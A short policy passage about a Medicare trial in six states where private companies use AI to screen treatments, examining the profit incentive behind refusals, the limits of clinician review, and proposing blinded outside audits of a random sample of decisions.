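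The US Medicare programme, which insures older Americans, has gone further by using AI in individual decisions. In January 2026 it began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments should go ahead. A qualified clinician must make any refusal, but the companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, so they gain when it refuses to pay.

An AI system that screens treatments has no interest of its own, but in this trial its owner does. The clinician is supposed to be the safeguard, but whether that works depends on how much time the clinician has for each case and what happens to one who often disagrees with the system. Patients and their doctors can appeal, so wrongful refusals are more likely to be discovered than a summary that omits a side effect. Medicare could learn more by having clinicians from outside the companies review a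 random sample of approvals and refusals without knowing what the system recommended.
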